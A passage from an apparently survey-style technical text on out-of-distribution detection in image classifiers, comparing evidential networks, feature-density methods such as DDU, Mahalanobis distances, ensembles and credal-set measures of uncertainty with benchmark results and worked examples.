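Hölle and colleagues demonstrated this with a million points from two overlapping normal distributions, with means of −0.4 for "in-domain" and 0.4 for "outlier". Halfway between the means, the evidential detector's output was a distribution with a sharp peak at 0.5. Farther out, where data were sparse, the distribution became flatter, while an ordinary detector grew more confident. The ordinary detector's confidence is correct in this experiment, since the true probability of an outlier at x = 6 is 99.2%, although they call it overconfident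 extrapolation. Caution is easier to justify in road scenes, where pasted objects are only stand-ins for the real ones.

The loss itself doesn't explain the sharp peak. As in the 2018 evidential network, the regulariser pushes evenly ambiguous inputs towards the flat Dirichlet. Here the logarithmic loss is ln 2 for any output (a, a), so it doesn't counteract the regulariser, and the ideal output is exactly (1, 1). The peak presumably depends on details of training, such as stopping before the regulariser reached its full weight.

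On five road benchmarks, Hölle and colleagues compared the evidential detector with an ordinary one that had the same features, layers and training data. Average precision measures how many of the flagged pixels really are outliers, averaged over thresholds:

| Benchmark | Average precision, ordinary | Average precision, evidential | False positives, ordinary | False positives, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
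| Anomaly track | 92.6% | 94.2% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Obstacle track | 86.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Lost and Found | 73.7% | 80.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Road Anomaly | 91.3% | 93.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9% | 95.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Average | 87.4% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The evidential detector did better on every benchmark. The largest gain was on Lost and Found, which contains boxes and pallets unlike the pasted COCO objects, so the method seems to help when the training outliers are unrepresentative. Hölle and colleagues also report the lowest average false positive rate of any method in their comparison, but few of the others have results on all five benchmarks. On the four benchmarks that also have results for UNO, which was trained on more varied data, the evidential detector's reported false positive rates average 2.8%, against 2.4% for UNO.

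It is less clear that the gains come from separating ambiguity from missing evidence. The final score is the ratio of the two Dirichlet parameters, so it is 1 both for a pixel with plenty of evidence on each side (1001, 1001) and for one with almost none (1.01, 1.01). It doesn't use the vacuity, which would distinguish them. The score does moderate alarms that have little evidence behind them. Evidence of 500 against 10 gives a ratio of 46, but equally one-sided evidence of 0.5 against 0.01 gives only 1.5. A rare kind of bicycle that slightly resembles a pasted object would then rank below an outlier with strong evidence, which could explain the lower false positive rate. To handle ambiguous and unfamiliar pixels differently, an engineer would have to use the vacuity as a second score, which Hölle and colleagues didn't test on the road benchmarks.

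## Measuring distance from the training data in feature space

A classifier computes its logits from the features in its last hidden layer. If an image's features lie far from those of every training image, the image is probably unfamiliar. A detector can therefore use the density of training data around the features to check whether an input is familiar and, if it is, use the softmax entropy to check whether it is ambiguous. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 should have high density and high entropy, while a shoe should have low density, so the detector can ignore its entropy.

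This approach needs no training outliers, and an engineer can add it to a classifier that is already trained. A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D²(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where z is the feature vector of x, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class in each direction. The distance is in units of that variation, so a given shift counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary. Lee and colleagues proposed it for detecting outliers in 2018. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, their good results also relied on altering the input images slightly, combining several layers and tuning on example outliers.

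### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues first posted their own version, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), in 2021 and published it at a conference in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss. The network must have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs.
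2. Pass the training set through the network once more and record the features. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c, the covariance Σ_c and the share of the training data π_c.
3. For a new input, calculate the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the Gaussian density. If it falls below a threshold set from the training data, report an outlier.
4. Otherwise, read the softmax entropy. High entropy means an ambiguous in-domain input, and low entropy means a clear one.

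Posterior networks also estimate a density for each class, but they train it together with the features. DDU fits its Gaussians after training the classifier, so the density can't interfere with that training. It gives each class its own covariance matrix, which Mukhoti and colleagues found to work better than the shared matrix used in the Mahalanobis distance.

An outlier's softmax entropy varies from one trained network to another, so DDU checks the density first and uses the entropy only if the density shows that the input is familiar.

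*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2024) instead combines the two signals in one output. It scales the density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies all the logits by it before the softmax. An outlier with a density near zero then gets logits near zero and almost uniform class probabilities, which prevents overconfidence. But a fully ambiguous digit already has equal logits, so its probabilities are uniform whatever its density, and it is again confused with an outlier, as in outlier exposure. Bui and Liu note that a user can recover the separate signals by reading the density and the softmax of the unscaled logits, as in DDU.

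### Why one mixture model can't supply both signals

The Gaussians in DDU also define label probabilities, since q(y | z) is the share of the density at z that comes from class y. It might seem simpler to use these and drop the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that one mixture generally can't be the best model for both purposes. The argument starts from the identity

−ln q(y, z) = −ln q(y | z) − ln q(z)

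Fitting a Gaussian to each class minimizes the average of the left-hand side. The best label probabilities would minimize the first term on the right, and the best density would minimize the second. At the minimum of the sum, the gradients of the two terms cancel. Unless both are zero, a small change to the mixture could lower either term but would raise the other. With one Gaussian per class, both gradients can be zero only if the classes are perfectly separated in feature space, which is impossible when the data is ambiguous.

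A small example shows the conflict. Suppose images of 4s cluster around −3 on a single feature z and images of 9s around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators mislabel 4% of the images. The mislabelled images pull the class means in to ±2.76 and raise the standard deviation to 1.54. At z = −3, the fitted mixture of two Gaussians gives the label 9 a probability of 0.1%, although 4% of the images there carry that label. Halfway between the clusters, the fitted density is about twelve times the true value. Raising the 0.1% to the correct 4% would require the two Gaussians to overlap far more, which would make the density even less accurate.

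Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar test with three classes, two features and 4% label noise. The class-by-class fit had a density loss of 4.76, close to the best possible mixture's 4.71, and a label loss of 0.217. A model trained only to predict labels had a lower label loss (0.179) but a much higher density loss (5.30). On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified images almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was nearly twice as large (4.1% against 2.2%). These results support taking the density from the Gaussians and the entropy from the softmax.

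### Feature collapse

The density is useful only if outliers have different features from in-domain inputs. Cross-entropy trains a network to separate the known classes, but not to preserve other differences between inputs, so the network might give a shoe the same features as the digit 4. This is called feature collapse. No density estimator can then distinguish the two inputs, because it uses only their features.

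The proposed remedy is to require the features to preserve distances between inputs, within limits:

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) is the feature vector, d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same features. The upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would harm accuracy on new images.

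Residual connections and spectral normalisation are meant to enforce this condition. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c) ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x₁ − x₂‖

With c = 0.5, the block keeps at least half of every distance. But the guarantee shrinks with each block, so eight in a row, the number in a ResNet-18, would be guaranteed to keep only 0.4% of the original distance. If c is 1 or more, there is no lower limit. Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a spectral normalisation coefficient of 3 in their digit experiment, so this argument guarantees nothing for their network, and the case for the method rests on measurements. They also adjusted the architecture to lose less information. For example, a standard shortcut that shrinks an image reads only one pixel in each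 group of four, and they replaced it with an average over all four.

Another weakness of the condition is that the distance between images is usually a distance between pixel values, which often doesn't match how much the images differ in meaning. Moving a 4 a few pixels sideways can change more pixels than turning it into a 9. And because two cats can look very different from each other, a network could preserve the distance between a dog and every cat and still place the dog in the middle of the cat features.

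### Inputs between two class centres

DUQ, an earlier method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, has a centre in feature space for each class and measures how far an input lies from the nearest one. Its score falls with distance like the height of a bell curve. As Mukhoti and colleagues explain, the features of an ambiguous input lie between two centres, so it seems far from both. If the centres for 4 and 9 are six standard deviations apart, a handwritten digit halfway between them is three standard deviations from each and scores 1.1% of the maximum. A shoe three standard deviations from the centre for 4, on the side away from the 9s, gets the same score, so measuring distance in feature space doesn't by itself distinguish ambiguous inputs from outliers.

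DDU can avoid this if the training data contains enough ambiguous inputs. Half the scrawls carry the label 4 and half the label 9, so they stretch both Gaussians towards the gap between the classes. The size of the effect depends on how common they are. Take one feature again, with clear digits around −3 and 3, ambiguous digits around 0, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The fitted densities are:

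| Ambiguous share of training data | Clear 4, at −3 | Ambiguous digit, at 0 | Outlier, at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.157 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The scrawl has about 32 times the density of the outlier when half the digits are ambiguous, but only slightly more than twice the density when 1% are. It would then be hard to separate the two with a threshold, and DDU would make nearly the same mistake as DUQ. Real networks have hundreds of features, and a scrawl might not land exactly in the middle, but the example suggests that DDU works best where ambiguity is common in the training data.

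### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST by combining ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to short codes and reconstructs them. Decoding a mix of two digits' codes gave an image between the two. They drew several labels for each image from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers, and discarded images on which the classifiers disagreed, since these were mostly junk. This left 60,000 ambiguous images for training and 10,000 for testing.

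They trained three networks on it and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as the outliers:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early image classifier | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

These values are AUROCs. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, as it should, but the entropies of the clothing images ranged from low to high, overlapping with both. Feature-space density was similar for the clear and ambiguous digits. In the ResNet-18, it was much lower for the clothing images than for either group of digits.

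Because half the test digits are ambiguous, we can also use the averages to estimate the AUROC for that half. Density's overall AUROC was 99.91%, so its AUROC for the ambiguous digits must have been at least 99.8%, even if it separated the clear digits perfectly. If entropy scored 99% on the clear digits, it scored only about 67% on the ambiguous ones. These digits were designed to be ambiguous, so they provide much more direct evidence than misclassified photographs can.

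The test still favours DDU in several ways. Half the training data is ambiguous, which is the easy case in the earlier example. Discarding the images on which the ensemble disagreed probably also removed the most unusual-looking scrawls, and pictures of clothing are easy to tell from digits. The networks also differ in more than their residual connections, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of preserving distances. In real photographs, ambiguity and unfamiliarity may be harder to separate. The 2026 study of facial expressions found that its unfamiliarity score also rose with the annotators' disagreement.

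Density also changed as it should with more training data, unlike the precision of many Dirichlet models. When the training set grew from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of test images rose from −1,715 to −325, while the average softmax entropy fell only from 0.32 to 0.27. With 1% of Dirty-MNIST, however, the average log density was about −270 trillion. That subset has only about 120 images per class, too few to estimate how the 512 features of a ResNet-18 vary together. Some directions then appear to have almost no variation, so a small shift along one of them produces an enormous distance. DDU therefore needs many examples of each class, or a simpler covariance matrix.

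### Choosing which digits to label

The distinction is useful in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits, repeatedly chose five more images to label, and retrained the network each time, up to 300 labels. With a pool of clean MNIST digits, the network reached 90% accuracy after 245 labels when they chose the images with the highest softmax entropy, and after 160 when they chose those with the lowest density in feature space.

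In the next experiment, the pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, 61,000 images in all. Choosing which images to label by DDU's density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while choosing by entropy never gave more than about 50%. Choosing by entropy selects the ambiguous digits, whose labels do little to help the model classify clean ones. DUQ and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU, while disagreement within an ensemble did about as well as DDU.

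The success of density is slightly surprising, because the first 20 images were clean and ambiguous digits should have had low density at first. Presumably the system selected a few of them early on, which raised the density of the others enough that it no longer selected them. The pool also contained no true outliers. If it had included shoes, a rule that selects low-density images would have sent them to people for labeling, so a system that draws on an uncontrolled source would need another way to exclude irrelevant images.

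### Results on standard benchmarks

The main benchmark results for DDU date from 2021 and 2022. Mukhoti and colleagues averaged 25 training runs of a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with many features per layer, and measured these AUROCs:

| In-domain data | Outliers | Ordinary network, entropy | DDU network, entropy | DDU network, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 94.4% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
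| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.4% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 77.4% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.5% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

Density was the best score in every row, and it also beat DUQ and SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a different kind of output layer. But the middle column shows that part of the improvement came from spectral normalisation. With CIFAR-100 as the in-domain data and house numbers as outliers, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of plain entropy by 8 points, and density then added only 2. Small gains from density are to be expected on data with few ambiguous images.

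The constraint on distances also seems to affect how well the density detects outliers. In a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 without spectral normalisation, density detected TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 78.1%, worse than the same network's entropy. Spectral normalisation raised the density's AUROC to 83.1%. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was at most 2 points, and Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the residual connections already provide most of the benefit there.

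Outliers were much harder to detect among larger images. The in-domain data was ImageNet, and the outliers came from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool softmax classifiers. In the January 2022 version of the paper, a ResNet-50's entropy scored 50.7% and its density 59.4%, and a wider network's density scored 63.2%. Density did better than entropy, but it still ranked an in-domain photograph as less familiar than an outlier about two times in five.

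### Differences the classifier never learned

In 2025, Li and colleagues argued that such failures are built into the approach. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as outliers. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. A network can learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks by recognizing fur, legs and ears, so learning how cats differ from dogs would not help it with the task.

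This is a realistic case of feature collapse. Li and colleagues don't describe using spectral normalisation, so their experiment doesn't directly test DDU. It does show that spectral normalisation would have to move dogs outside the range of variation among cats, which preserving pixel distances doesn't guarantee.

To measure how much of the error comes from missing information, researchers trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both in-domain images and the actual outliers, which real detectors don't see in training. They then tested it on new examples of each. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, they conclude that the features lack the information needed to separate them, and they call one minus its AUROC the irreducible error. For ImageNet classifiers ranging from a ResNet-18 to a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, the oracle couldn't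 clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might extract more from the same features. For example, if outliers surrounded the in-domain features evenly on every side, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would identify them easily. In the experiments, though, the linear oracle consistently beat the best real method, so it is a reasonable guide to how much real methods could improve.

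### Too many irrelevant features

Even when the features do contain the right information, a distance can bury it under variation that has nothing to do with being an outlier. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space. Suppose an outlier differs from in-domain inputs by five standard deviations in one direction and looks ordinary in all the others, and suppose the features are Gaussian. The AUROC then depends on how many directions the distance includes:

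| Directions included | Average squared distance, in-domain | Average squared distance, outlier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 57 | about 95% |
| 512 | 512 | 537 | about 70% |

The outlier always adds 25 to the squared distance. But with 512 directions, the squared distances of ordinary inputs vary by about 32 either way, so an extra 25 is easy to miss.

Li and colleagues measured the effect by using the actual outliers to choose features. They found the main directions of variation in the combined data and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed almost all of the gap between the distance's AUROC and the oracle's.

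It is hard to choose which directions to keep without knowing what the outliers will look like, because any direction might matter. For a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Methods that choose directions from in-domain data alone gave the transformers little or no benefit. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to maximum probability helped with textures but not consistently elsewhere.

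A more accurate density doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that assumes equal variation in every direction. As the fit to the in-domain data got steadily worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD got steadily better. The density also depends on the units of the features. Stretching one region of feature space lowers the density there without changing which inputs are outliers, whereas the density ratio between outliers and in-domain inputs stays the same. So "optimal density" in the argument for DDU means the best description of the training features, which doesn't necessarily make the best detector.

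### Large pretrained models

Large networks trained on broad collections of images are much less likely to lack the relevant features. A model trained on millions of images of cats and dogs will probably represent the difference between them, even if its final task involves only cats. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that scale helped maximum logit even more than maximum probability. At the 95% threshold, the share of missed outliers fell from 85% for a ResNet-18 to 45% for their largest model, a DINOv2 ViT-G/14. On Textures, it fell from 57% to 34%.

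Yet the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5% for that model, so even a classifier trained on the outliers ranked an in-domain image as more outlier-like than an outlier about one time in twenty. That is a fairly good result for a difficult test, and it seems unlikely to be a fundamental barrier because the error was still falling with scale, though Li and colleagues describe the progress as extremely slow. The larger problem was the gap between the oracle and the best real method, which remained large as the models grew. Choosing the right features for the Mahalanobis distance, again using the outliers, closed much of that gap.

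Some of the apparent gain from pretraining may also come from having seen the outliers. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that detection with maximum probability generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, and was much better for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This larger collection has many more classes and is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. Broad pretraining is still useful, since an engineer may well want a network that has seen most kinds of object, but the benchmark then overstates how well the network would detect something absent from its pretraining data.

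The road-scene detector of Hölle and colleagues also used DINOv2 features. Its strong results on boxes and pallets suggest that training outliers can indicate which features matter even when they don't resemble real outliers. But the detector again depends on training outliers, which density-based methods were meant to avoid.

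## Disagreement between models as the signal

A density detector fails when a network gives an outlier the same features as its training images. Another approach is to compare the predictions of several networks. Training on digit images largely determines a network's output for digits but barely constrains its output for a shoe, so networks trained separately may label the shoe differently. Given a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, they should all predict about 50/50.

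To build a deep ensemble, engineers typically train about five copies of one architecture from different random starting weights and average their class probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each input through the network several times, often about ten, with different units switched off each time.

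Two models are enough to show the idea:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrawl | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0 |
| Shoe | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | ln 2 | 0 | ln 2 |

The models' average predictions are identical for the inputs, so maximum probability and entropy computed from those averages can't separate them. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the mean entropy of the individual models' predictions, separates them by the largest amount possible with two classes.

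A small ensemble can miss disagreement by chance. Suppose each trained network is equally likely to classify the shoe as a 4 or a 9, with complete certainty either way. Two networks agree half the time, and all five networks in an ensemble of five agree one time in 16. The mutual information averages 0.35 for two networks and 0.58 for five, compared with 0.69 for infinitely many.

### What disagreement implies about a single network

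If an ensemble separates the shoe from the scrawl by disagreement, some member must rank them the wrong way round by entropy. This result from Mukhoti and colleagues, their Proposition 5.2, has a condition that matters in practice. Let H be the ensemble's total entropy, I its mutual information and A the mean entropy of its members, so that H = I + A. Suppose the outlier's mutual information exceeds the ambiguous input's by more than δ, and their total entropies differ by at most ε. Then

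A(outlier) − A(ambiguous) < ε − δ

If δ is at least ε, the members' average entropy is lower for the outlier, which gives the result. Someone who trains a single network can't know in advance whether it will be one of those members.

The condition usually fails when the in-domain input is clear, because a clear input has much lower total entropy than the outlier. Suppose two networks both predict (0.99, 0.01) for a clear digit, but (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) for an outlier. The outlier has more mutual information (0.06 against 0), but each network's prediction also has higher entropy for the outlier than for the digit. A single network's entropy can therefore separate outliers from clean images and still fail to separate them from ambiguous ones.

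In Mukhoti and colleagues' one-dimensional experiment, the total entropy of the five-network ensemble was high both where the labels overlapped and in the gap between the training clusters. Its mutual information was high only in the gap. The networks' disagreement in the gap made mutual information useful there, but it also made the individual networks' entropies unreliable.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that networks will disagree about outliers. In another experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The ensemble had high entropy only along the boundary between the classes and made confident predictions for points far from both crescents. Mutual information can't exceed the ensemble's entropy, so it must have been low at those points too. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the data being so simple that all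 the networks generalize in the same way.

### Entropy and mutual information on benchmarks

Mutual information should be the better outlier score for an ensemble because it removes data uncertainty, but on standard benchmarks it often does no better than entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues measured both scores on the same ensembles, using five networks for the CIFAR datasets and three for ImageNet:

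| In-domain data | Outliers | Network | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | Wide-ResNet | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Wide-ResNet | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Wide-ResNet | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | ResNet-50 | 51.2% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Wide-ResNet-50 | 51.8% | 58.0% |
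| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | VGG-16 | 51.9% | 56.6% |

Most CIFAR-10 images have one obvious label, so subtracting data uncertainty barely changes their scores. The subtraction mainly affects the outliers, and it can remove useful information. If every network predicts (0.6, 0.4) for an outlier, its entropy is a fairly high 0.67 but its mutual information is zero. Much of an ensemble's benefit on these tests comes from averaging, since ensemble entropy beat single-network entropy by 1.6 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10.

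Mutual information did 4 to 6 points better than entropy on ImageNet, though both did poorly. Many ImageNet photographs have several valid labels, so removing data uncertainty should help more there. However, the ImageNet-O photographs were chosen because they fool softmax classifiers, which also puts entropy at a disadvantage.

Mutual information has a clearer advantage on deliberately ambiguous data. On the noisy MNIST digits, mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout performed much better than an ordinary network's entropy, though these scores came from different models. Mukhoti and colleagues' active learning experiments compared both scores on one ensemble of three networks. With a pool of clean digits, the ensemble needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy using mutual information to choose images, and 185 using entropy. When ambiguous digits outnumbered clean ones by 60 to one, mutual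 information did about as well as feature density, while entropy fell further behind as the number of labels grew.

### Other measures of disagreement

In December 2025, Hofman and colleagues compared three measures of disagreement, each derived from a different loss. The log loss gives mutual information. The Brier loss, a squared error, gives the average squared distance between each model's probabilities and the mean across models. The zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, gives a measure that is zero whenever all the models favor the same class.

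They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, photographs of scenes and house numbers as outliers. The models came from ensembles, dropout or a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around one network's trained weights and draws variants from it. Averaged over the three sets of outliers, the AUROCs were:

| Source of the models | Mutual information | Brier measure | Zero-one measure |
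|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 83.4% | 82.7% | 70.6% |
| Ensemble | 86.3% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Laplace approximation | 85.8% | 84.7% | 82.0% |

Mutual information was best in all nine combinations of method and outliers, though it never led the Brier measure by more than 1.3 points. The zero-one measure did worse because it ignores differences in confidence. If two models predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4), the zero-one measure is zero, but the mutual information is 0.14. Ignoring confidence also made the zero-one measure the best of the three for active learning, where a label is most useful if the models disagree about which class is most likely.

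This comparison included only measures of disagreement, so it doesn't show that mutual information beats entropy. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the *probly* benchmark had higher AUROCs than any in this table, although differences in training prevent a direct comparison.

Disagreement can also be represented by a credal set, which is a set of plausible class-probability vectors with no weights attached. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a credal set and a second-order distribution from the same predictions. The second-order distribution gives every model's prediction equal weight. The credal set contains every probability vector in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest that any model gave it.

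Mutual information and the credal set respond differently when only one model disagrees with the rest. Suppose four of five models give the digit 4 a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1. The mutual information is 0.25, and it rises to 0.36 if a second model also gives it 0.1. The credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of model, with ten training runs each. These included ensembles, dropout, and ensembles that share weights to reduce computation. They used three measures for each representation. Label-wise variance is another name for the Brier measure. The Wasserstein measure is the smallest total distance from the predictions to any single probability vector. For credal sets, the entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Maximum mean imprecision is the widest gap between the upper and lower probabilities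 of any group of labels. Generalized Hartley adds up the probability that the set leaves unassigned within each group of labels, giving larger groups more weight.

| Measure | Ships from other datasets | Corrupted ship images | House numbers | Pictures of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 86.9% | 82.5% | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| Label-wise variance | 86.6% | 83.0% | 76.9% | 84.7% |
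| Wasserstein | 88.2% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| Entropy difference (credal) | 85.2% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Maximum mean imprecision (credal) | 87.7% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| Generalized Hartley (credal) | 88.6% | 85.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |

The in-domain data was ship photographs in the first two columns and CIFAR-10 in the others. Generalized Hartley had the highest average on every test, with mutual information about 2 to 6 points behind. Hofman and colleagues didn't test generalized Hartley or the Wasserstein measure, so this doesn't contradict their results. But mutual information beat label-wise variance on only two of the four tests here, so its small lead over the Brier measure may not hold for other models and datasets.

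These results don't establish that credal sets are better than second-order distributions. The Wasserstein measure came second on three of the four tests, while the entropy difference, a credal measure like generalized Hartley, came last on both ship tests. Generalized Hartley is impractical with many classes because it considers every subset of the labels. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, but a thousand classes have about 10³⁰¹. The outliers in the ship tests are still ships, so a high score partly reflects flagging images that the classifier might label correctly.

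The *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues gives some support, at a larger scale, for using disagreement as the signal. On ImageNet with far outliers, a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network, as did a credal method that keeps models whose fit to the training data is close to the best. The leading methods again included both kinds of representation.

### Does disagreement vanish with enough data?

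Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between models can't be the right signal for outliers, however well we measure it. As in-domain data accumulate, the range of plausible parameters narrows. With unlimited data, all plausible models would agree and model uncertainty would be zero. Outliers would still exist, so model uncertainty can't identify them.

They illustrated this with features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear layer on these fixed features to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about its weights. As the training set grew, the distribution over the weights narrowed and outlier detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network. Their maps show the maximum probability of the averaged prediction, not the mutual information.

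The distinction matters because a detector only needs to rank inputs, and a ranking can survive when all the scores shrink. In a two-class linear model with plenty of data, mutual information is approximately

I ≈ p(1 − p) s²/2

where p is the predicted probability and s² is the variance of the logit across plausible models. This variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so ten times as much data makes every score about ten times smaller and leaves the ranking almost unchanged.

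Mutual information may rank ambiguous inputs above outliers. Suppose an ambiguous input has p = 0.5, while an outlier has p = 0.993 and ten times the logit variance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the ambiguous input and 0.007 for the outlier, so the ambiguous input has almost four times as much mutual information despite its smaller logit variance. In this model, confident outliers still produce some disagreement, but too little to rank them correctly.

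Whether all plausible models eventually agree also depends on the type of model. In-domain data by themselves can determine a function only where the data lie. A linear layer extends what it learns there to every other input, if the training features vary in every direction. A more flexible network can fit every digit perfectly and still output anything for a shoe. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs such a case, in which more data of the usual kind never reduces the uncertainty.

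Even a linear layer can behave this way if one of its features is always zero for digits. Suppose a shoe has a value of 5 on that feature and zero on all the others. The training data contain no information about the feature's weight, so the weight's distribution stays the same as the prior. If the prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the shoe's mutual information stays at about 0.45 however many digits the layer is trained on.

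An ensemble's response to the same shoe depends on whether training uses weight decay. The gradient for the unused weight is always zero, so without weight decay the weight keeps its random starting value in each network, and the networks disagree about the shoe. Weight decay would shrink that weight to zero in every network. If nothing else in the layer favors either class, all the networks then predict 50/50, as they would for an ambiguous digit.

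So the objection rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that disagreement must fail for flexible networks. Some decline in disagreement is desirable, because outliers stand out more clearly if the decline is mainly on in-domain inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues found that an ensemble's average mutual information on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 0.46 to 0.05 as the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the data. A comparable measurement on outliers would show whether the gap between outliers and in-domain inputs widens in practice.

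### Responses to the objection

In their 2025 comparison, Hofman and colleagues cite the objection as a reason not to treat mutual information as the best score for every kind of outlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but still consider outlier detection a more sensitive test of uncertainty measures than detecting a model's mistakes.

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, respond with a different method, though they don't claim to resolve the objection. They build a credal set by comparing an input's features with those of the training images. Each training image adds evidence for its label, weighted by a Gaussian function of its distance from the input. If the weighted label proportions are p̂ and the total evidence is e(x), the credal set contains every probability vector p that satisfies

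KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e(x)

Here α sets how plausible a vector must be to stay in the set. With α = 0.95 and 100 units of evidence split evenly between two labels, a scrawl's probability of being a 4 lies between 48% and 52%. With only 0.01 units split evenly, a shoe's probability of being a 4 could be almost anything from 0 to 100%.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data, this method reached an AUROC of 93.1% against CIFAR-100 and 92.9% against TinyImageNet. The best results among six other credal methods were 91.8% and 91.2%. This method also scored highest on house numbers (98.0% versus 97.2%) and photographs of scenes (94.1% versus 92.0%).

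Because this method compares inputs with training images, it is more like a feature-density method than a measure of disagreement, and it has similar weaknesses. A dog whose features match those of cats would get plenty of evidence, while a scrawl in a sparse gap between two classes would get little. The objection about unlimited data also applies to some extent, because a Gaussian weight is never exactly zero. If its width stays fixed, enough training digits would give even a shoe substantial evidence. The scrawl would still have far more, so the method could still rank the shoe as the more likely outlier.

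### Missing information in questions to language models

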